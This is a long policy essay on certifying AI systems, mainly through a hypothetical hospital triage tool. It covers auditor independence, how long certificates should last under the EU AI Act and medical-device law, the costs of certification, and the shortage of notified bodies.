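The main failure at PIP was a shallow audit. TÜV Rheinland, the auditor, presented itself as another victim of the fraud. A dishonest manufacturer could also have deceived an auditor chosen and paid by a regulator, if that auditor had likewise announced its visits and stayed with the paperwork. EU medical-device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. An auditor of the triage tool could similarly run unannounced tests on the version in use at a hospital.

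Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

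Boeing's authorised employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

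Delegation at Boeing thus left the FAA unaware of a danger that people acting on its behalf had seen. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over who may act for it. An accredited outside auditor is more independent than an employee, so the Boeing case applies most directly to proposals that put a developer's own staff in charge of checks. But a regulator that leaves all testing to outsiders could also lose the ability to recognise a bad audit.

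### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

If a regulator assigned the triage company's auditor at random, the €400,000 in future business would no longer depend on pleasing the company. The regulator could also back-check audits by repeating some of them. If it repeated a fifth of all audits, and each repeat had a three-in-four chance of detecting a wrongful approval, the chance of discovery would rise from 5 to about 19 per cent and the expected loss from €250,000 to roughly €960,000.

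Random assignment works only among auditors who can do the job. Chimneys are much alike across Gujarat, but an auditor who specializes in face recognition may know nothing about AI systems for sepsis. The regulator would have to draw from a short list, and if the list had two names, each auditor would still expect to audit the same company again. The European Commission will choose the notified body for biometric systems that its AI Office supervises, but the developer will still pay that body directly. Having the Commission choose removes much of the conflict of interest, but the Gujarat experiment did not test assignment without central payment.

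*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. This would break the direct financial link between developer and auditor. ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one developer, at a level that suits the size of the market. For frontier AI, the cap would have to be high. Even an auditor that divided its work equally among five developers would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each if it had no other clients, so a 10 per cent cap would force it to find other business.

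Rotation limits how long an auditor can profit from one client. EU law generally requires large listed companies to change their financial auditor after ten years. A new auditor may notice problems the old one had stopped looking for, but it has to learn the client's systems first, and a developer could take advantage of its inexperience. A developer that chooses each replacement can also replace one friendly auditor with another, so rotation is more useful when someone else assigns the auditor.

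Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it, and one who recently worked there may have to judge decisions she helped make. But few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked for a developer. A long ban would exclude some of the best auditors, so it may be wiser to let former employees audit a developer's competitors but not the developer itself. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties and standardising the terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for a favourable auditor.

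Liability increases what an auditor loses if it approves a bad system. But a small firm with €1 million in assets can't pay €5 million in damages, so the AI Act is right to require notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. Insurance protects patients, but it does less to make auditors careful unless the insurer charges careless ones more. Very strict liability could also scare competent firms away. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners do the same checks, and reduce it once the public has to rely on private auditors. This is a sensible compromise because the protection would be strongest when an auditor's mistake does the least harm.

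To identify auditors who do poor work, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. They also propose accrediting frontier AI auditors at several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities, so that a cybersecurity expert could not claim to be qualified to judge biological risks.

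The PCAOB's record is a reason to want such a body but to expect only modest results from it. Its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these firms had known for two decades that inspectors might read their files. Without inspections, investors would have had little idea how often auditors fell short.

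### The case for government examiners

ARI would rather start with government examiners than private auditors. It argues that frontier AI has no healthy market of independent verifiers and may never have one. Federal teams would test models, and a permanent oversight team, like the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices.

The blueprint distinguishes between two judgements. Whether a developer follows its published safety framework is a technical matter, and accredited private verifiers could eventually help to decide it. Whether that framework is good enough is a policy question, which ARI would always leave to government. Private verifiers would come in only for kinds of risk where the regulator had certified that enough of them were available:

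1. Government examines every developer alone.
2. Government and a private verifier that the developer has chosen each examine the developer.
3. Two private verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one while government assigns the other.

Even in the last phase, government would still do some of the examinations, so that its staff could reproduce a verifier's work. If two assessments differed markedly, there would be a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. This arrangement resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and would also reduce the risk that the regulator no longer understands what it approves.

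Government examiners don't depend on a developer for fees, but companies can influence them in other ways. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Politicians can interfere too. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". It proposes binding officials to published standards and court review. Brundage and colleagues prefer a private market with public oversight because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff and flexibility.

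More inspections do not automatically improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment in Gujarat in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits based on the inspectors' own suspicions. Government examiners of AI would therefore need the freedom to act on an incident report or a whistleblower's tip, and ARI's blueprint gives them that freedom.

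Government examination is most practical for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and each examination could prevent enormous harm. Far more companies make medical software, and a ministry that tried to examine every triage tool itself would need specialists in dozens of fields. The ministry could instead choose an accredited firm to do the first audit, then retest a random sample of the tools that pass.

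## Why certificates expire and what can end them early

Even a competent, independent auditor can only certify the triage tool as it was on the day of the decision, but a hospital may still be relying on the certificate years later. An expiry date limits how long it can do so, and other rules can end the certificate sooner if something important changes.

### Why a certificate needs an end date

The most obvious reason for certificates to expire is that developers keep changing their systems. The triage company will fix bugs, retrain the tool on new records and adjust the point at which a patient counts as urgent. Most of these changes will probably be improvements, but the auditor won't have tested any of them.

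A tool can also get worse while its code stays the same. A hospital might start receiving patients from several nursing homes, buy blood pressure monitors that read slightly low, or hire nurses who seldom override the tool's rankings. The company hasn't changed the tool, so it has nothing to report to the auditor.

New attacks appear after the tests, and medical knowledge advances. For example, researchers may find that a sign the triage tool ignores is an early warning of sepsis, and an auditor who knew this would ask for different evidence.

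Certificates also expire because standards rise. Suppose better tools appear, and the regulator lowers its limit from 2 misplaced patients per 1,000 critically ill adults to 1. The certified tool misplaces 1.2, so it would no longer qualify, but if its certificate had no end date, it could stay on sale beside newer tools that had to meet the stricter limit. The regulator could apply the new limit to every tool immediately, but then every company would need an assessment at once, whereas end dates spread the assessments over several years.

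An end date also means that the company has to show its tool is still safe when the certificate is about to expire. Without an end date, an official who doubts the tool must collect evidence against it, mostly from records that belong to the company and the hospitals. The end date matters most when nobody is paying attention, because a neglected tool then leaves the market. But it can also remove a good tool just because the auditor has a backlog.

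### Article 44 and other validity periods

Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certificate is valid for the period written on it, up to a maximum of four or five years depending on the type of system. A notified body could therefore give a new kind of system only one year. But most developers can choose their notified body, and a body that regularly issued one-year certificates would probably lose customers to one that issued four-year ones. The article has not changed since legislators adopted it, according to Holistic AI's *Article 44*.

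The developer has to request a renewal, and the notified body must then reassess the system under the procedure that applies to it. Each renewal can last as long as the original certificate. A supplement, by which a notified body approves a change to a certified system, is valid only while the main certificate is. If the notified body approves an update in the last month of a four-year certificate, that approval expires with the certificate. A developer can't extend a certificate by having small updates approved.

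| Certificate | Longest period | Checks in between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: listed uses | 4 years | Periodic audits, at no fixed interval |
| EU AI Act: AI in Annex I products | 5 years | Periodic audits, plus any that the product law requires |
| EU medical devices | 5 years | Audits at least once a year |
| Management systems, under ISO/IEC 17021-1 | 3 years | Audits at least once a year |
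| Vehicle cybersecurity management, under UN Regulation No. 155 | 3 years | The approval authority may check at any time |

Certificates for management systems, including AI management systems, follow a three-year cycle that begins with a two-stage audit. The auditor then carries out a lighter surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit before the end of the third.

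UN Regulation No. 155 requires a car maker to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. The approval of a vehicle type has no such end date, but if the maker's certificate expires, the authority must reconsider the vehicle approvals that depended on it and may withdraw them. This is a sensible way to connect process and system certificates, because a company that can no longer show that it handles security properly should not keep approvals that assumed it could.

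A certificate for an AI system can last longer than one for a company's office procedures, which is odd because the procedures usually change more slowly. A five-year certificate is reasonable for a lift or a toy, whose design may stay the same throughout, but it makes sense for software only if something else can end it sooner.

Article 44 also does not require hospitals to stop using a tool when its certificate expires. A general certification law would have to settle whether they must. Continued use could expose patients to an outdated tool, but an overnight shutdown could also be dangerous, especially where nurses have stopped practising triage without it. The law could set a short period in which hospitals may keep using the tool while they return to manual triage, unless the auditor has found an immediate danger.

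### What can end a certificate early

If a developer substantially modifies a system, the system needs a new assessment even if its certificate has not expired. Under the AI Act, in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, a modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The duty applies even if the developer has stopped selling the system and only current users will receive the change.

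| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company offers the triage tool for children | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |
| The company replaces the ranking software with a language model | Almost certainly | The change is unplanned and could affect accuracy |
| The company corrects a spelling mistake on the login page | No | Compliance is unaffected |
| The company retrains the tool within limits set at the first assessment | No | The company planned the change |
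| A hospital's patients become older and sicker | No | The system itself is the same |

The definition does not cover the last row, because a change in the patients is not a change to the AI system. Such a change can still make the tool as dangerous as a bad update can, and the auditor will learn of it only through monitoring, at a surveillance audit or when the certificate expires.

Small updates can cause a similar problem. If the tool misplaces 1.2 in 1,000 critically ill adults and each of ten updates adds 0.1, the rate rises to 2.2, above the regulator's limit, even though none of the updates looked important. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one it certified, not only with the previous version.

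A serious incident can also lead to the loss of a certificate. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include malfunctions that directly or indirectly cause a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment. Such an incident doesn't end the certificate automatically, because the test under Article 44 is whether the system still meets the requirements. One death may be consistent with the error rate that the auditor accepted.

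If hospitals use the triage tool on 12,000 critically ill adults a year, at 1.2 errors per 1,000 the auditor should expect about 14 patients to be triaged wrongly. Sixteen would not be alarming, but chance alone would produce at least 30 in fewer than one year in a thousand. If the auditor and the company agree in advance on the number that triggers an investigation, they won't have to argue about it after a death, when the company has the most to lose.

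If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the notified body sets. Its response must be proportionate to the problem. A restriction might, for instance, exclude patients with head injuries. The notified body must give reasons for its decision and report the decision to the national authority that supervises it. The developer must be able to appeal.

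Surveillance audits can have the same result. Suppose the auditor visits the triage company after a year and finds that nobody has investigated hospitals' complaints for six months. The tool may still be working perfectly, but the company would not know if it weren't. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor must suspend a management system certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. If the company doesn't solve the problem in the time allowed, usually no more than six months, the auditor withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

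Repair deadlines are reasonable for faults in the paperwork, but harder to defend when patients may die before the deadline. In those cases, the auditor should restrict the tool immediately and lift the restriction once the repair has passed a test.

### Changes the auditor approves in advance

If every change required a new assessment, companies would put off repairs. The AI Act avoids some of this delay by excluding planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the developer determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

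The words "and its performance" are important. A company can easily plan to retrain its tool every three months, but it can't know exactly how well each new version will work. It can only promise that performance will stay within certain limits, and the auditor has to decide whether those limits are safe. A plan for the triage tool might work like this:

1. Every three months, the company retrains the tool on recent records from the same hospitals, with the same kinds of input.
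2. It tests the new version on records that it didn't use for training.
3. It releases the new version only if the tool misplaces no more than 2 in 1,000 critically ill adults and the gap in missed urgent cases between men and women stays below 2 percentage points.
4. It compares the first month's rankings with what happened to the patients, and returns to the previous version if the results are worse than the test predicted.
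5. It sends the auditor the results of every test, including those that a version failed.

The plan would not cover children or a new type of model, because the auditor had no evidence about either. A promise to "improve the tool continuously" shouldn't count as a plan, because it would cover any change.

Such a plan is weak if the company uses the same test records every quarter, because the tool may improve on the test without improving in hospitals. The auditor should instead run the test on recent records that it does not share with the company.

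Medical-device regulators are adopting similar plans. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft reform of EU device law, would have notified bodies sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without telling anyone, those it only has to report, and those that need approval first. A notified body and a manufacturer could also agree on a "predetermined change control plan". The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* compares this provision with British proposals, which would allow these plans only for software.

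Advance approval suits a triage tool better than a frontier model. A company that retrains a triage tool on similar records can roughly predict the result, whereas a new generation of a general-purpose model may have abilities its developer did not expect. A plan for such a model could reasonably cover new filters and minor updates but not a new training run.

### How long a certificate should last

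A simple model can show how the speed of change affects how long a certificate should last. It is illustrative, since nobody has measured most of its inputs. Suppose that material changes, meaning those important enough to make the certificate outdated, arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per month. The chance that none has arrived after *t* months is e^(−*λt*).

If a material change arrives every six months on average, *λ* is 1/6 per month. The probability that the certificate still describes the system is then 61 per cent after three months, 14 per cent after one year and 0.03 per cent after four years, the AI Act's maximum certificate term for listed uses.

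Shorter validity periods keep certificates accurate, but each renewal costs money. Let *C* be the cost of one renewal, *L* the monthly loss from relying on an outdated certificate, and *T* the validity period in months. Assume only a renewal reveals that the certificate is outdated.

- Renewals cost *C*/*T* per month.
- If *λT* is small, the chance of a material change during the period is about *λT*. On average the change arrives halfway through, so the certificate is then outdated for *T*/2 months.
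- The expected loss over the whole period is therefore about *L* × *λT* × *T*/2, or *LλT*/2 per month.

The total monthly cost is *C*/*T* + *LλT*/2. To find the lowest total, set its derivative with respect to *T*, −*C*/*T*² + *Lλ*/2, equal to zero. This gives

*T* = √(2*C*/(*λL*)).

Suppose the triage tool undergoes a material change once every five years on average (*λ* = 1/60), renewal costs €60,000, and an outdated certificate causes €50,000 of harm a month. The best period is then √(2 × 60,000 × 60/50,000), or 12 months. Because *λT* is only 0.2, this is close to the exact answer of about 13 months. Renewal and outdated certificates together would cost about €10,000 a month, compared with about €17,000 with a four-year certificate.

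The harm *L* is the hardest number to estimate, because it requires putting a price on deaths and injuries. But the square root in the formula reduces the effect of errors in *L*. If the harm were four times as large, the best period would fall only by half, to six months.

Good monitoring allows longer certificates. If the auditor learned of three-quarters of material changes immediately and dealt with them, only a quarter would be left to find at renewal, and the best certificate length would double to two years. A legislator could therefore offer longer certificates to companies that let the auditor monitor their systems closely.

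The approximation gets worse when changes are frequent. With one material change every six months and the same costs, the formula gives 3.8 months, but the exact answer is about five. If renewal cost more than €300,000, which is the harm from six months with an outdated certificate, regular renewals would never be worth the money. The auditor would have to respond to each change instead of waiting for a renewal date.

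### The proposal to drop end dates for medical devices

Europe may soon stop putting end dates on certificates for most medical devices, probably including the triage tool. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the five-year maximum for device certificates. Certificates would stay in force while notified bodies reviewed each device periodically, with the extent of the review depending on the device's risk. Notified bodies could still set an end date where justified, for example if a breakthrough device entered the market with limited clinical data and its maker had to collect more.

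The Commission's reason is that renewals create administrative burden, uncertainty and unnecessary cost. The trade association COCIR, whose members make medical imaging equipment and health software, complains in its *Re-certification under MDR/IVDR FAQs* (2025) that recertification is about as broad and deep as the first assessment, even though the notified body has already reviewed any substantial changes when the manufacturer reported them. COCIR wants notified bodies to verify those changes instead of examining the whole file again.

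This is a good argument, and the model above gives it some support. If material changes arrive every six months, fewer than one certificate in 20,000 would still describe its system after five years. Nearly all the protection then has to come from other checks, because the end date comes far too late. The UK government also notes that notified bodies would keep their power to suspend or withdraw a certificate, or to limit a device's intended purpose.

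But COCIR's argument assumes that the manufacturer recognised and reported every important change. Renewal partly checks that assumption, and it can also reveal problems from changes that nobody had to report, such as a shift towards older patients or a series of harmless-looking updates. Repeating the full first assessment may well be wasteful for a hip implant that stays the same for a decade, but if a manufacturer updates its software every month, somebody should occasionally examine the whole tool again.

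The Commission's package would also weaken some other checks. If a device has no safety issues, notified bodies would need to audit its manufacturer only every two years. They could replace visits with remote audits, and they would make unannounced visits only "for cause". The rule on unannounced visits is the most worrying, because the auditor of the breast-implant maker PIP saw no reason for suspicion, and a similar fraud might not trigger an unannounced visit under the new rule. According to the model, if monitoring gets weaker, certificates should have a shorter period, not an unlimited one.

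The reform would tighten supervision of the notified bodies in some respects. It would abolish their full reassessment every five years, but teams of national and outside experts would help monitor them at least every two years. This could help make auditors more careful, although it would not replace re-examining the devices.

*MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), a position paper from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, supports the aims of more predictable and efficient assessment. But it warns that reduced scrutiny could leave oversight weaker than it was under the laws that the current rules replaced. Notified bodies earn fees from this scrutiny, so they are not neutral, but they know better than most what their audits find.

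The Council of European Dentists objects that notified bodies could interpret "proportionate" reviews differently. One might review a device every 12 months and another every 24. Manufacturers could then choose the more relaxed one, which a fixed maximum partly prevents. The Council also fears that, without an expiry date to give the manufacturer time to respond, a notified body could suddenly suspend a certificate over a minor fault. This objection is weaker, since notified bodies can already suspend certificates before they expire. Finally, the Council wants a complete list of the exceptional cases in which a notified body may still set an end date, so that end dates don't become routine.

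National governments broadly support the reform, but several are wary of the combined effect of its simplifications, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Their caution is reasonable, because the package both lengthens the gaps between audits and removes the end date from certificates. Either change might be safe on its own, since frequent audits or expiry dates would remain as a check. The Commission evaluated the existing law and estimated the savings from its proposal, but decided that a full impact assessment was unnecessary, so it is hard to tell how many dangerous devices the abolished renewals would have caught.

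The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original, and that Parliament as a whole aims to vote in early 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) summarises the negotiating position that EU governments announced on 8 December 2026. The governments would also end routine recertification every five years, but higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves would be reassessed once, five years after the first assessment. Negotiations can start once Parliament has adopted its position, and the UK government expects the EU to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027. Certificates under Great Britain's rules will still last at most five years for now, although the British regulator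 is considering a similar change.

The reform could also exempt the triage tool from Article 44, because the Commission wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and most of the Act would then no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could write AI requirements into device law instead, but it would not have to include an expiry date for certificates. If the governments' exception covers only devices as risky as heart valves, those devices would be reassessed, but the triage tool might never face another full assessment unless its maker substantially modified it, even though its software changes every few months.

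### Certificates that lapse when an assumption fails

Brundage and colleagues describe a certificate that would state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, its safety settings and how people access it, and define which changes are material. The developer would keep a current record of these conditions. If one of them changed, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it.

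Different parts of an audit would then go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining what changes slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an incident would trigger a separate review. Automated tools would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings, and warn people when a system departs from what the auditor certified.

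For the triage tool, the certificate might list these assumptions:

- Hospitals use the certified version, or a later one that the approved plan allows.
- A nurse can override every ranking.
- No more than 15 per cent of a department's adult patients are over 85.
- Staff rarely have to resuscitate patients whom the tool ranked as non-urgent.

If several nursing homes began sending their residents to one hospital, the share of patients over 85 there would pass the limit, and the auditor would learn of it within weeks. The company would not have to report this change as a substantial modification, and if the certificate had only an end date, the auditor might not find out for years. The auditor could also restrict the certificate for that hospital alone.

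Other industries have versions of this rule. In information security, certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. An aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems change more often than most products in regulated industries, and their behaviour may shift gradually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's capabilities should lead to recertification.

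Sensitive alarms would also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a certificate depends on 20 measurements, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18 per cent each month and 91 per cent over a year. If every alarm suspended the certificate, hospitals would repeatedly lose a good tool. Most alarms should therefore lead only to a quick review, with immediate suspension reserved for a few unmistakable failures, such as a hospital running an unapproved version.

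The auditor also needs measurements it can trust. A developer that runs its own monitoring can choose a definition of "resuscitated" that keeps the number low, or report a bad month late. Hospitals could avoid this by sending the triage data directly to the auditor.

Even perfect monitoring covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. If researchers discovered a new early sign of sepsis, every listed condition could still hold while the tool overlooked patients who showed that sign. An end date makes the auditor check what the original list left out. Brundage and colleagues mention time-limited validity as one way to stop people relying on outdated findings, and a regulator could combine an end date with monitoring. The triage certificate could last two years, with an immediate review if an important assumption failed before then.

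## What certification costs and whether there are enough auditors

If certificates last two years instead of four, auditors have to carry out twice as many renewals, which requires more money and more qualified auditors. A small company may lose more money waiting for an auditor than it spends on the audit.

### What the triage company pays for

The table shows what the triage company might spend. All the amounts are invented, but they help to show which costs matter most.

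| Cost | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety case | €120,000 | Two people writing for six months |
| Quality management system | €250,000 | Setting up procedures and records, before yearly upkeep |
| Auditor's fee | €60,000 | 60 days of work at €1,000 a day |
| Repairs | €50,000 | Stopping the tool from ranking head injuries, and a retest |
| Delay | €600,000 | 15 months without a profit of €40,000 a month |
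| Renewal | €60,000 every two years | Another 60 days of the auditor's work |

Getting the first certificate costs the company €1.08 million. Delay accounts for more than half of this and the auditor's fee for less than 6 per cent, so a faster audit would help the company much more than a cheaper one.

A careful company would test its tool, keep records and repair faults even if no law required it, so only the spending beyond that is a cost of certification. The delay protects patients if the tool turns out to be dangerous. But if it is better than unaided nurses, some patients it would have saved will die during those 15 months, and financial accounts won't include those deaths.

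The company pays the auditor, but it will try to recover the money by charging hospitals more. Notified bodies' costs are also rising, because the AI Act requires them to employ specialists. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wanted officials to consider compensating them. Without compensation, notified bodies would probably pass most of the increase on to companies in fees.

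EU device law requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but a manufacturer can't estimate the final bill well from a daily rate, because the bill depends on how often the auditor sends the file back. If each round of questions added ten days, three rounds would raise the triage company's fee from €60,000 to €90,000.

### Estimates for the AI Act and for frontier AI

In the impact assessment published with its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system, which it assumed to be around €170,000. Verification would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500, and users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the system needed it.

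The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, gave far higher estimates in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, and estimated that a company with a turnover of €10 million might have to spend up to €400,000 if it deployed a high-risk system.

Both sides relied on a study that CEPS, another think tank, led for the Commission. The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance is about €401,000, which matches the critics' figure for a small company. Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that many companies already have such a system and that most AI would not be high-risk.

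Their objection to the €31 billion figure is convincing, since the Act's high-risk rules do not cover most AI. It is less convincing for the €400,000 figure, which could be about right for a new company that has never made a regulated product. The Commission's average is more useful for a company that already has most of the procedures.

The Commission's verification figure is also too low to use as a price for the kind of outside audit the triage tool needs. At €1,000 a day, it would pay for three to eight days of an auditor's time. That might be enough to check paperwork, but not to trace missing patients through the records of six hospitals. All these estimates predate the final Act and its 2026 amendments.

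Reports on audits of frontier AI usually describe the testers' time and access but not the price, though computing costs give a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Repeating that search would cost an auditor over $1.4 million in computing alone, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

That would ruin the triage company, but a frontier developer would lose far more from delay. If a new model brought in an extra $100 million a month, a two-month audit would cost the developer $200 million in revenue. Frontier developers would therefore have good reason to pay for many more auditors if this made audits faster, but somebody else should choose the auditors.

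### Whether certification protects large companies from small ones

Engine, the startup group, told NTIA that mandatory certification would protect established companies from new competitors. The main reason to believe this is that many of the costs do not depend on a company's size. The triage company spends €480,000 before its first certificate, not counting the cost of delay. That is €2,400 per hospital if it sells to 200, but a newcomer with ten customers would have to recover €48,000 from each.

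Delay also hurts newcomers more. A large company can rely on income from its other products while it waits. A startup with €1.2 million that spends €100,000 a month will run out of money in a year, and a medical-device certificate often takes longer.

The evidence from medical devices is hard to interpret. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study that the consultancy EY did for the Commission. The study found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. High fixed costs would have this effect, because they make products with few customers unprofitable. But large companies drop such products too, so the finding doesn't show that small companies lost business to large ones. It also doesn't show how many of the dropped products were useful to patients and had no good substitute.

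Small companies make up much of the medical device industry. In a survey of manufacturers and their representatives for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), 76 per cent of 213 companies had fewer than 250 employees, and 57 per cent had fewer than 50. But the survey was voluntary and companies that had already closed could not answer it, so it would miss the strongest evidence that certification drives small companies out.

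Transitional rules favour established companies more clearly. When the EU's current device rules took effect in 2021, many older products could stay on sale under their old certificates, while most new products of the same kind needed an assessment under the stricter rules. The AI Act's exemption for unchanged systems already on sale could have the same effect on triage tools, so that a newcomer might need a full audit while an older competitor needed none under the Act. This advantage would come from the exemption rather than from certification itself, so legislators could reduce it by ending the exemption on a fixed date.

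Certification can also help small companies. A hospital that has never heard of a developer may trust an independent auditor. Without a certificate, it might buy from a famous brand or insist on its own checks. If 200 hospitals each ran their own check, and each check took €5,000 of the triage company's staff time, the company would spend €1 million, about twice what its first certificate costs before counting the delay. The saving depends on hospitals accepting the certificate instead of repeating the work.

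The AI Act requires notified bodies to take smaller companies' size into account when setting fees. Under the 2026 amendments, as adopted, these companies can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. They may also run a quality management system that suits their size. The amendments extend the last two measures to somewhat larger companies, so that a business doesn't lose them as soon as it grows.

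Every company must still meet the same standard of protection. This is right, because a trial needs the same number of critically ill patients to prove a low error rate regardless of the developer's size. The reliefs therefore save a small company some paperwork but little of the cost of collecting evidence.

Engine's objection is strongest for specialised products with few customers. It is much weaker for frontier AI, because a company that can afford to train one of the most capable models can afford an audit.

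### Auditors for the AI Act

The AI Act probably had few designated notified bodies, if any, in late 2026. An auditor can't become one until its country has a notifying authority, the national body that designates and monitors notified bodies. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name this authority and a market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, tracks their progress:

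| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
| --- | --- |
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither authority | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

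DEKRA holds a Dutch accreditation for biometric AI, but in June the Netherlands had only draft legislation on who would designate notified bodies. Even an accredited auditor might therefore have had no authority to apply to for notified-body status.

Medical-device auditors may have to wait even longer. After legislators agreed the 2026 amendments, Team-NB warned that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. If designation then took nine months, an auditor would have about ten months before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028. Most device certificates take longer than that, so the triage company could miss the deadline even if it applied on the auditor's first day. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but they have been through a similar process before and are probably right about the timing.

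The 2026 amendments save time by letting an auditor that works under several product laws apply for AI Act designation only once and reuse documents from its earlier designations. Existing product auditors can use their 18-month allowance only if a previous assessment has confirmed their independence and competence.

These auditors must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The amendments set no deadline for the authority's answer, so an auditor might lose its temporary power while waiting. The measures let existing assessors start sooner but don't train new ones, so they help only if those existing assessors have time to spare.

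A new list of codes may worsen the shortage of auditors in some specialities. The codes cover the type of product, the kind of biometric use and the underlying technology, and each auditor's designation specifies the codes it is competent to assess. This should keep auditors to subjects they understand, but it also divides a small number of auditors into smaller groups.

Missing standards add to auditors' work. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development. Team-NB expects this to make assessments more complex. The lack of standards also increases the number of assessments, because makers of biometric systems can avoid a notified body only if suitable standards or common specifications exist.

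AI auditors will also have to compete for staff. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires outside assessment of some digital products, and many of the same security experts could do that work. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, no outside assessors ("notified bodies") had been designated under the act by 8 September 2026. Member states were supposed to try to have enough of them by that December.

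The Commission relies on its own staff to evaluate frontier models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models. If all 36 spent 200 days a year on evaluations and the unit examined 20 models a year, each model would get 360 person-days of work. That would allow a serious review, but the unit surely has other duties, and mandatory certification would require it to finish each review before the model's release.

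### The medical-device backlog

Medical devices are the best guide to what might happen when many products need new certificates at once. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, manufacturers needed new certificates for existing products, and notified bodies needed new designations before they could issue those certificates.

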